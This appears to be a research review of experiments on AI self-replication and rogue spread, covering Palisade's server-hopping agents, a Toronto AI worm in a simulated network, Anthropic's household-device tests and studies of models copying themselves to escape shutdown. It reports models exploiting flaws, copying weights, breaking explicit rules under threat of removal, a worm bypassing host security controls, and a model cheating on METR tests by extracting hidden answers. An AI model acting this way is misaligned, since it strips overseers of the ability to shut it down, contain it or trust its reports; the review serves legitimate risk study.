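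Larger models did not always do better. Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest model in the table whose number of weights is public, did better than an older Qwen model with 122 billion weights. It also matched GPT-5.4's score of 33%, but the two scores are only loosely comparable because the models ran in different harnesses and had different tasks. GPT-5.4 had to install the 122-billion-weight Qwen model, which needs two H100s, while Qwen3.6-27B only had to copy its own, much smaller set of weights onto one A100.

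### From one hop to the next

A chain of self-copying can continue only if each copy can do what the original did. To test this, Air and colleagues saved the state of a server on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, restarted from there, and set the copy to attack a new server with a different flaw. Excluding refusals, the success rate fell from 19% on the first hop (9 of 47) to 9% on the second (10 of 114) and 6% on the third (6 of 94).

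Each of these rates applies only if the previous hop succeeded. An agent with one attempt at each hop would complete all three about one time in a thousand. But a program can try again, and at 6% per attempt, a copy that made a dozen independent attempts would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once, provided its failures did not alert anybody.

It matters more for the growth condition whether copies get worse with distance from the original. If they do, b falls at each hop, and an outbreak would slow down even if nobody fought it. Break-ins succeeded more often on later hops, with copies taking full control in 94% of runs on the second hop and 96% on the third, compared with 64% on the first. But a smaller share of the runs that got the weights across ended with a working model: 10 of 22 on the second hop and 6 of 16 on the third, compared with all nine on the first.

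The copies may have been working from untidy installations that an earlier agent had set up. But the target servers also changed from hop to hop, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of a worse copy from that of a harder target. The difference between 9% and 6% is also small enough to be chance. Testing the later copies on the first server would help settle this.

Air and colleagues also ran a chain of attacks across four rented machines, each in a different country, without containers or saved states. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine and did not intervene again. At each hop, the agent found a different flaw, took control, copied its weights and harness, and passed the instruction to the new copy, which attacked the next machine. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment, though the last copy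 was still running and could have continued.

This run shows that the chain does not depend on the artificial conditions of one server and that distance is hardly an obstacle, but it does not establish how often such a chain would succeed. If every hop had the model's 33% success rate on the first hop, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries. In a related test, where sub-agents had to launch the next hop themselves, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs. The researchers had rented all four machines in the chain, fitted each with a suitable GPU, and arranged for each copy to find the next target at a known address.

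### What the success rates leave out

The published percentages exclude refusals, which makes sense for a test of capability. A refusal reveals little about what a model could do if it complied, and anyone who holds the weights of an open-weight model can train the refusals away. For a company that sells access to a model, the success rate over all runs is more informative. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. Neither figure is very stable, because refusals depended partly on how the researchers worded the task.

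Refusals matter more in a chain because a copy that refuses its instructions makes no further copies. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time on the first hop, never on the second and 78% of the time on the third. Over all runs, including refusals, its success rates on the three hops were 7%, 9% and 1%, which do not show the steady decline in the published figures. A person who wanted the chain to continue would presumably use a model that did not refuse, and a model pursuing its own aim would have no reason to refuse.

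Only the Qwen runs in the table are self-replication in the strict sense, because Claude and GPT had to install Qwen3.5-122B instead of their own weights. The highest rate among the Qwen runs is 33%, but open-weight models may reach a rate similar to Opus 4.6's 81% once they are as capable.

The servers were also much easier to enter than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw of a common type and lacked a web application firewall, a limit on repeated attempts and intrusion detection software. Each web application held login details for the machine it ran on. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real applications rarely do this, and that an intruder would normally need several more steps to get that far. Each server had a GPU and enough disk space for a copy of the model.

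Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, told The Guardian that such test environments were like "soft jelly", as quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the research was valuable but expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told the same newspaper that the world was quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

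O'Reilly and Ladish are talking about different machines. O'Reilly is describing a company that watches its network, and the experiments give no reason to doubt him there. Ladish's prediction requires thousands of machines with powerful GPUs and almost no protection. Air and colleagues did not count such machines, and they couldn't have done so by experimenting on purpose-built servers. Researchers can't lawfully release an agent onto strangers' computers to find out, but a survey of servers exposed to the internet could give a rough idea.

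The experiments also stopped early, counting a run as a success once the copy gave its first answer. The success rates therefore do not show whether the copy would have survived a restart, a full disk or an owner noticing the GPU use. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found models weakest at two stages, setting up on a new machine and staying on it. Palisade's results show great improvement in setting up but provide little evidence about staying.

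The agents counted in Fudan's results and those in Palisade's experiments copied themselves because researchers told them to. The experiments therefore resemble a criminal releasing an AI worm more than a model acting on its own initiative.

### Later models in 2026

Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic published tests of later models in October 2026. In their simplified tests, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and stronger models completed the whole cycle. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

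This can be reconciled with Palisade's results. Qwen3.6-27B has fewer than 30 billion weights and completed the cycle in May, but in only a third of the runs that it did not refuse, so it may often have made mistakes. The machines may also explain some of the difference. Palisade's agents copied themselves to servers with data-centre GPUs, while Zhou and Freeman were interested in models that could run on cheap household devices, which have far less memory and computing power.

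## Experiments on spread through networks and home devices

In the server experiments, an agent attacked one machine at a time, and the researchers had made sure it could find the address. A real network has dozens of machines of different kinds, most of which can't run a large model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rated the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It weighed RepliBench against the larger Fudan study and concluded that neither showed a model replicating through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and avoiding detection. Two experiments from 2026, which the review did not consider on this point, include a few more of those obstacles. A group led from Toronto released a worm in a simulated company network, and Anthropic tried to do without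 data-centre hardware.

### A worm in a simulated company network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an AI worm and ran it unattended in an isolated network for a week at a time. Most of the group work at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop them by patching the flaws those attacks exploit. The group tested whether a worm could instead work out an attack for each machine it encountered, using a language model small enough to run on one GPU.

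The network had 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on the researchers' own servers. They included Linux servers, Windows machines and smart devices. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in each, either a publicly documented software bug or an ordinary mistake such as a default password. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others. It used an open-weight model from 2025 with no extra training.

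The researchers did this 15 times. In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and got working copies of itself running on 20.4. The copying continued for about five generations on average, and two runs reached a seventh.

The paper says the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% appears to be 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses identified. The paper's replication figure, 61.8%, is a share of all 33 machines.

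Only 44% of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded. Most failures came from errors in the attack code, after the model had correctly identified the machine's weakness. The worm compensated by trying again, often from a different copy. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, three tries at the same machine would succeed 82% of the time and five would succeed 94% of the time. But after a week of retries, the worm had still not taken over about ten of the 33 machines. So some machines were much harder than others for this model, and sending more copies of it did not fully solve the problem.

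The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Guan and colleagues point out that this gives defenders more time than a conventional worm would. That may still be too little for a company that takes ten days, the median, to notice an intruder, although this worm was much noisier than a careful human intruder.

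Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, whereas in the growth formula b stays constant and each new copy adds to the pace. The worm gained about three machines a day over the week, which makes b about 3 per day with one copy but less than 0.2 with 20. b fell partly because the network was small and the worm took over the easiest machines early. The worm might have accelerated in a much larger network, but 33 machines are too few to tell.

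The worm could also use flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. The researchers added three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026 and gave the worm access to the published descriptions. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The WannaCry worm of 2017 used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. A worm that can act on a description within days of publication would leave owners much less time to install a fix.

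### Machines that can run the model

Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. A copy on any of the others was a small program that sent its requests to a model running elsewhere. The design combines the two kinds of replication. Most copies were only files, like the agent that Alice told to copy itself, but they were designed to call a model on captured hardware instead of a company's service.

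This worm therefore had no account for a company to close, and a company's usage limits and refusals did not affect it. To stop such a worm, defenders have to remove it from the infected machines or disconnect them.

Guan and colleagues are right that the worm has no single point of failure, because copies switch to another GPU machine when one goes down. But they go too far in saying that the worm would keep working if any subset of the captured machines were disabled. If defenders disconnected all five GPU machines in the network and blocked traffic to any GPU machines outside it, the copies on the other 28 machines would have no model to call. Machines with GPUs are few and expensive, and their owners usually know where they are, so they are a good place to start for a company with limited time to protect its network.

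The main runs did not fully test the worm's ability to sustain itself on captured hardware. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several copies of the network at once, so they served all the worm's requests from a shared pool. At the start of a run, this pool stood in for machines the worm had supposedly captured earlier, elsewhere. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed its model and started a copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). The paper therefore demonstrates each part of the cycle, but not a week-long outbreak that ran only on GPUs the worm had captured. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting with one GPU machine might spread more slowly.

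This also affects comparisons with Palisade's experiments, in which agents had to transfer and start a whole model. In the main runs, 88% of the machines the worm took over ended up running a copy, but each copy only had to start a program and connect to the pool. The 69% figure is a closer comparison, though the Toronto harness also had ready-made tools for copying.

Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's success mostly to the harness. They argue that earlier tests, which found small models too weak for this kind of work, used harnesses that were too simple. The Fudan team made the same criticism of OpenAI's and Google's tests.

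### What the test network left out

Every machine in the network had a flaw, whereas real networks mix vulnerable machines with well-maintained ones. If only a tenth of the machines in a network of 33 had suitable flaws, the worm could enter about three, and its copies would spend most of their time on machines they could not enter. Every machine could also reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case, since companies can divide their networks so that one captured machine exposes only a few others.

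The researchers installed no antivirus or intrusion detection software, and nobody tried to stop the worm. But they also deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and it left recognisable patterns that a monitoring team could have looked for. A real outbreak would probably involve some defence and some concealment. The 15 runs included neither, so they can't show which would matter more. The experiment gives an estimate of the growth condition's b on an easy network, but not of its d.

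Guan and colleagues also withheld much of the harness and the worm's code so that criminals could not use them. This was responsible, but other researchers can't easily check how much of the result came from the model and how much from tools people had written for it. The group is working on a way for vetted researchers to apply for access.

The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, and in some cases this got around security controls on its host machine. The researchers expected that a program with full control of a machine could disable any safeguard there, so they enforced the network's isolation from outside the virtual machines, and the isolation held throughout. A company that relies on software inside a machine to contain an agent does not have the protection of an outside barrier.

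### A model spread across fifteen TV boxes

Even the Toronto worm needed a data-centre GPU. Zhou and Freeman tested whether cheap household devices could replace it. Such devices are numerous and often insecure, and few owners would notice if one were running a heavier load than usual.

The main obstacle is memory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each, or about $825 in total. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the model they had chosen, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights, so they split the model into pieces and ran one piece on each box.

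The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens to think through one step and choose an action would take about 43 minutes per step (1,000 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 2,560 seconds), while an ordinary chatbot writes that much in well under a minute. The agent would complete about 34 steps a day.

If taking over one more box required 100 such steps, it would take about three days. The model needs 15 boxes to run, so collecting enough for another copy would take about 45 days. Zhou and Freeman suggest that a replicator on household devices would double in a matter of days. To spread that fast on these assumptions, it would need either a smaller model or much less work for each new device. The boxes in a real outbreak would also be in different homes, where people would sometimes unplug them, and the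 connections between them would be slower than in a laboratory.

Even a doubling time of days would produce a large outbreak if nobody responded. Going from one device to a million takes 20 doublings, which is 60 days at three days each and 140 days at a week each. This assumes no device drops out and more are always within reach. A conventional worm can spread around the world in hours, so a slower one would give defenders more time to study it, but only if somebody noticed it while it was small.

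In a second test, a model with 9 billion weights got inference running on 8 of the 9 unfamiliar types of hardware the researchers gave it. Conventional malware needs a programmer to prepare it for each type of device. This result suggests that a small model could do some of that work itself, so the variety of household devices would offer less protection. It does not show that the model could find or break into those devices.

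A model of that size would not fit on one of the TV boxes either. Developers often compress models to about half a byte per weight, but 9 billion weights then still take up 4.5 gigabytes, more than the box's memory. The models that fit comfortably are much weaker. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put one with a billion weights on a small home computer, also with 4 gigabytes of memory, and let it control three devices. It followed its three rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of devices and did not exist. This was one person's informal test, but it suggests that the smallest models are far from being able to plan an intrusion.

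### Copying between simulated devices

The test that came closest to replication used eight cloud machines imitating Android devices rather than real household devices. The researchers put the machines behind a firewall, placed an AI worm on one, and told it to find the others, copy itself across and get a model running on each. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2 completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is wide, from about 38% to 96%.

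The researchers made it trivial to get into each machine by giving it an open connection that required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. The Toronto worm had to find and exploit a flaw in each machine, whereas the difficult part of Anthropic's test was getting the software and a model to work on the new machine.

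GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. It was too large for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a smaller model on each device. In Palisade's experiments, Claude and GPT also installed a different model rather than themselves. Whoever controlled the server in Anthropic's test could have ended the outbreak by switching it off, which a replicator on household devices is supposed to make impossible. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman's acknowledgment that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

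Smaller models did better when earlier copies had left notes for later ones. According to Nolan, 45% of first-generation attempts at setting up a model succeeded, compared with up to 84% in later generations. In Palisade's chain, by contrast, a smaller share of later copies got a model running, though those copies also faced different servers. It is therefore unclear whether copies generally get worse with distance from the original. This may depend on whether each copy can read what the previous one learned and whether it has to deal with problems the previous one left behind.

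### The two lines that have to cross

To replicate across household devices, a model must be small enough to fit on them and capable enough to spread between them. The smallest model able to complete the whole replication cycle is shrinking as developers get more ability out of fewer weights. The largest model that common devices can hold is slowly growing as people replace old devices with better ones. Self-copying on household devices becomes possible once the first size falls below the second.

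As of October 2026, the smallest model known to pass Anthropic's simplified test was GLM-5.2, which is far too large to run on a TV box. Extrapolating from past progress, Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They think small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon afterwards.

The Dispute Index notes that Zhou and Freeman call the date a rough estimate. The estimate rests on a trend that could slow down or speed up, and the threshold is a test that did not require breaking in. A small model that passed the test would still have to get into real devices, some of which their owners and makers have secured.

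The forecast also leaves open whether cheap devices could run these models fast enough. The small models in the study have up to 30 billion weights. At half a byte each, these take up about 15 gigabytes, almost four times the memory of one TV box. If a model of this size matched GLM-5.2 tomorrow, it would fit on a good gaming computer, but on cheaper devices it would have to run in pieces, at roughly the 43-minute pace. Whether the lines have crossed would then depend on whether a replicator that slow could still replace the devices it loses.

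By early December 2026, the forecast had less than a month left. The obvious way to check it is to repeat the eight-machine test with the newest small models. *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a November study by Hintze (2026), provides some indirect evidence from a different task. Hintze asked 34 models to write a program that trains a tiny new language model that can reproduce the program. Five of nine leading models succeeded, and the models they produced could reproduce in turn. So did two of seven open-weight models with between 14 and 32 billion weights. Hintze also ran 18 compressed models locally, with up to 30 billion weights, and none succeeded.

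One of the two successful open-weight models was Qwen3.6-27B, which had also copied itself in Palisade's experiments. Qwen3.8-27B, a later version of the same size, failed. Progress among small models is evidently too uneven to forecast to the month. Hintze's task mainly tests programming, so the results neither confirm nor refute Zhou and Freeman's estimate, but they are consistent with small models being close to the necessary skill level and still unreliable.

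### Critics of Anthropic's warning

The study drew complaints of scaremongering within a day. Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system project Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ. Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that no machine required a login. He wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what its headline suggested. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, who accused Anthropic in his article of stoking fears with a threat that does not exist yet.

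Kurtzer is right about the set-up. The test involved no hacking in the usual sense and did not examine whether a model would spread without being told to. He is also right that no model in the test copied its own weights from device to device. Readers who saw only the headline, or a news report about smart ovens, could easily think that more had happened.

But most of these points are in the study itself, and its central claim is about what small models may soon be able to do. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reported that the researchers had simplified the tests and removed some security steps. Removing the login is a reasonable way to test whether a model can complete all the later steps. The result is misleading only if someone treats four successes in five as the success rate against real devices. How far the real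 rate falls below that depends on how many home devices are as open as the imitation ones, which an experiment on eight cloud machines can't measure.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, defended the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in ability. Anthropic says it published because preparation takes time. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), the company recommends making systems harder for AI models to spread through, but also says that people should "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". Securing systems is sound advice even if the forecast is wrong, because criminals already exploit insecure household devices. The advice to prepare for a lasting presence depends much more on the forecast being right.

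Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells access to closed models that compete with the open-weight models its study presents as a danger. That is a reason to look for supporting evidence from elsewhere, and the Toronto worm provides some. A mostly academic group built the worm, which ran on an open-weight model and did have to break into machines. It supports the claim that such a worm can adapt to different machines, but not the claim that one could soon run on TV boxes.

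### Could copied models evolve?

A population of copies would be harder to remove if it could evolve to escape notice. It can evolve only if the copies differ and pass their differences on to the copies they make.

Hintze argues that copying a weights file fails this requirement because the copies are exact, which leaves no variation for selection to act on. By this reasoning, the agents in the Fudan experiments replicated but could not have evolved, and neither could any worm that only copies its weights from machine to machine.

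Hintze then tested other ways a language model might reproduce, using tiny models with 10,000 to about 1.2 million weights. In the main design, the inherited material is a short program, which Hintze calls a genome. Running the program trains a new model to recite the program's text. The new model's recitation becomes the next genome, and any mistakes in it are mutations.

The simplest version was 1,791 bytes long. Over three generations, Hintze took 20 offspring from each model, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. All the others had fatal errors, because almost any change to a program that short breaks it. Hintze then added comments, which the computer copies but does not run. A spelling change in a comment did no harm, and all 20 offspring of the changed model inherited it, as did all 20 offspring Hintze checked in the next generation. So the models could inherit variation, and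 in further experiments selection improved them.

Selection also favoured more accurate copying, because most mutations are harmful. Unlike living things, a language model can reduce its copying error rate to zero, at which point it stops evolving. When Hintze treated the weights as the genome and let them mutate, the populations broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and then stalled.

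None of this transfers easily to models large enough to be dangerous. Hintze had a pre-trained model, Qwen3-0.6B, train a new model on its output. This took billions of tokens and days of GPU time, even though Qwen3-0.6B is very small by current standards. The new model learned the genome almost perfectly but only part of its parent's knowledge. Hintze concludes that large models can't feasibly reproduce this way for now. The study did not test copying the weights and then training the copy further, which would take less compute.

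Exact copying helps defenders because a defence that works against one copy should work against others in the same situation. But if training left the original with a harmful aim, every later copy will have that aim too, with no gradual drift to weaken it.

However, copies with the same weights can still differ in their code and notes. The Toronto worm sometimes changed its own code, and the copies in Anthropic's test used notes from earlier copies. If copies pass on such changes, Hintze's argument about exact copies does not rule out evolution through them. Testing for it would mean following many generations of agents and checking whether the changes that spread are the ones that help copies survive. The Toronto runs could not show it because each lasted only about five generations and nobody was removing copies.

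## Tests of self-prompting and of the choice to replicate

Researchers told the agents in the server and network experiments to spread, and most runs ended within hours. A catastrophe would need agents that keep pursuing a goal for weeks or months. If no person gave them that goal, it would also need a model that started copying itself without being told to.

Public experiments with self-prompting began in spring 2023 with AutoGPT, an open-source program that had GPT-4 set its own sub-tasks. It soon became known for losing track of its task and repeating itself. One user told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it did little more than search the web for information about weapons and post a few times on Twitter.

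### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is how long human experts need for tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR hires experts to attempt most of its tasks and runs each AI agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes humans, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

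*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, meaning the length of the tasks it can finish measured by how long they take a person, at about 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models have therefore passed 20 hours, which METR considered too short for rogue replication in 2025. If a working week is 40 hours and the trend continues, the horizon will reach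 a working month, about 170 hours, in the summer of 2027.

The recent values are rough. METR's older set of tasks had few very long ones, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The new set has longer tasks, but most of the human times are estimates. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller gain than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By this analysis, the past year's growth, all in the range of hours and days, is a larger achievement than the earlier growth in minutes.

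### From a fixed task to weeks alone

A time horizon of a week refers to tasks that would take a person a week, not to how long an agent can work alone. METR points out that agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. At five times human speed, a 40-hour task takes 8 hours. METR's original tasks also come with a clear goal and a computer-scored test of success. An agent living on rented servers would have to choose its own next task, judge whether the last one had worked, and cope with people trying to stop it.

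Models do worse on work that can't be scored automatically. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design an evaluation for METR's own research. Faisal reports that METR staff found none of the designs good enough to use, although they rated Claude Opus 5.5's as borderline. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

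In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal AI use to calculate time horizons at an 80% success rate. They were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's measurements were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of this gap probably arises because a model lacks the background knowledge that employees have, which a rogue copy in a stranger's computer system would also lack.

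An AI system can be active for weeks without doing one long task. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and spreading from machine to machine is partly like that. The Toronto worm ran unattended for a week on a fairly small model, repeating much the same job on each new machine. An agent that can complete only fairly short tasks might therefore keep spreading for weeks, but it would need to handle much longer ones to run a profitable business or prepare an attack on a power grid.

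### How long runs go wrong

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed. Agents forgot orders or assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, then went off on tangents and rarely recovered. These failures did not coincide with the model's memory filling up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

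Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025, when it had Claude manage a real shop in the company's office for about a month. Claude sold goods at a loss, and it was offering discounts again within days of announcing an end to discount codes. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and at one point it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer.

Models from 2026 can work for much longer on suitable tasks. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, with no active human intervention and at a cost of $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system. A compiler is a favourable case, however, because a computer can test it immediately. In *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026),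 early testers report that the model stays coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread.

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), swarms of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game, a project that needed taste. The games were all bad, and assigning roles or putting one agent in charge made little difference. Agents running on the older Claude models proposed hundreds of conflicting code changes, then abandoned most of them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the conflicts mainly by working together very little.

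Copies of one model also tended to make the same choice at the same time. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents that shared a limited job queue flooded it with 2.4 million requests, of which 117 got through. Anthropic expects agents with more varied backgrounds to behave less alike. But if rogue copies on shared machines did behave this way, they would interfere with each other, and the machines' owners would probably notice.

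### Small errors over a long chain

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the work. Its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about one in 23,000.

If the agent checks every step, catches nine mistakes in ten, and repeats a step until it passes, about one step in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed. The chance of getting through 100 steps then rises to about 90%, and through 1,000 steps to about 37%. Checking lets the agent complete ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

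Even so, an agent that takes one step a minute takes about 10,000 steps in a week. If it averaged one uncaught mistake per 1,000 steps, it would finish the week without one in about 1 of 24,000 attempts. To have an even chance of that, it could average no more than one uncaught mistake per 14,500 steps or so.

Most mistakes are not fatal. An agent that crashes a server can usually restart it. The dangerous mistakes are those it can't detect or undo, such as a false statement in its notes that it keeps relying on. A population of copies can also survive losing some members to fatal mistakes, as long as the others replace them.

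Real mistakes also cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would have helped only where the results were mixed. An agent may therefore get through thousands of familiar steps and then get permanently stuck on one it doesn't understand.

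Checking an agent's work helps only if the checks are reliable. Anthropic reported that one developer used Claude to rewrite Bun, a programming tool, in another language. The new version had a million lines of code and passed every existing test, but 19 faults were found later. Agents also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such runs.

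An agent that writes its own tests could pass them in the same way and record a success that never happened. But some checks are harder to cheat. For example, a hosting company will shut off a server if nobody pays the rent, regardless of what the agent has written in its notes.

### Instructions that spread by themselves

A self-prompting agent treats some of the text in its memory as instructions, and outsiders can exploit this. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) showed in a laboratory that a message sent to an AI email assistant could make the assistant repeat the message in its own emails, passing it to other assistants. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) showed similar spread among agents working together in one system.

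Such a message, like an agent that copies only its text files, needs no GPU of its own but depends on companies that can filter it or shut the service down.

Messages of this kind could also affect rogue copies. A copy that reads emails and web pages for weeks might take in an instruction that replaces its original aim, so even copies with identical weights could end up with different aims.

### Copying as a routine repair

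In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the propensity of 21 models to copy themselves unasked. They ran agents as services on a cluster like those companies use for their websites. In one setting, the agent's service had more requests than it could handle, and the researchers told the agent to take "appropriate measures" to make it healthy again. In the other, an automatic process kept removing copies of the service to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Neither instruction mentioned copying. The researchers concluded that over half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

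The overload setting strongly encouraged copying. A human engineer would also add copies of an overloaded service, the agents had the standard tool for this, and a trial counted as complete only if the service reached at least three copies. With closed models such as Claude and GPT, the model ran elsewhere, so a "copy" was only another instance of the agent's program.

Making more copies than the task needs, which Zhang and colleagues call overuse, is better evidence of a problem. The table gives results for ten of the models, with ten trials in each setting. For models with the option to reason at length before acting, the figures are for the version that doesn't.

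| Model | Overuse when overloaded | Overuse under threat of removal | Moved to a separate service under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| QwQ 32B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 3 | 0 |

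In the overload setting, the two Claude models averaged two new copies per trial, while Qwen2.5 72B averaged 6.6. Moving to a separate service took the agent out of reach of the process removing copies. Zhang and colleagues call this move an escape, but they had also defined it as the way to complete the task.

The paper concludes that a threat to survival can bring out risky copying that stays latent at other times. Four of the ten models fit that conclusion, including both Claude models, but five others showed less overuse under threat. The comparison between settings is also shaky, because three of the Qwen models launched at least one copy in four to eight of their ten trials under threat, yet the paper's total of copies made is zero for each.

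Zhang and colleagues also repeated the overload task with a rule against using the cluster's resources. o4-mini copied itself in 2 of 10 trials with the rule, compared with 9 without it. When the researchers added a warning that failure would lead to shutdown, it copied itself in 3. That increase could easily be chance, though they describe it as a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake. By their own figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied perfectly with the rule but Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in all ten trials, which contradicts their statement that the Claude models complied perfectly.

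The rule may have made the agents' task impossible. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier report from the same Shanghai laboratory, used only achievable tasks so that impossible ones would not confuse the results. The later trials show that some models will break an explicit rule to finish a task, but they are much weaker evidence that a model cares about its own survival.

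### Threats of shutdown

In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave several models a goal and then let each one find a memo saying that its developers planned to replace it with a model that had a different goal. The model also had access to the server where its replacement was to run. A few models tried to copy what appeared to be their own weights onto that server. OpenAI's o1 did so in about 2% of cases. The weights were dummy files, and the researchers had set up both the planned replacement and the server access. In many of the runs, they had also worded the goal strongly. The result showed that models could recognize a chance to escape and would occasionally act on it.

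The Fudan team's agents could copy themselves. In one scenario in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the researchers told agents to avoid termination while they worked, and some succeeded. Because the goal of surviving came from the instruction, these trials add to the evidence about what agents can do but show little about what they tend to do without such an instruction.

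In another, more informative Fudan scenario, the agent had an unrelated task, and its surroundings contained signs that people intended to shut it down. In some runs, it copied itself elsewhere without being told to, as a step towards finishing the task. However, the researchers had planted the threat and given the agent access to another machine. A real agent might come across both by accident, but nobody knows how often.

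### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment was part of the same study as the fantasy games and involved no threat of shutdown. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to rewrite a program on a fourth machine in a different programming language. At most one could succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model they tested.

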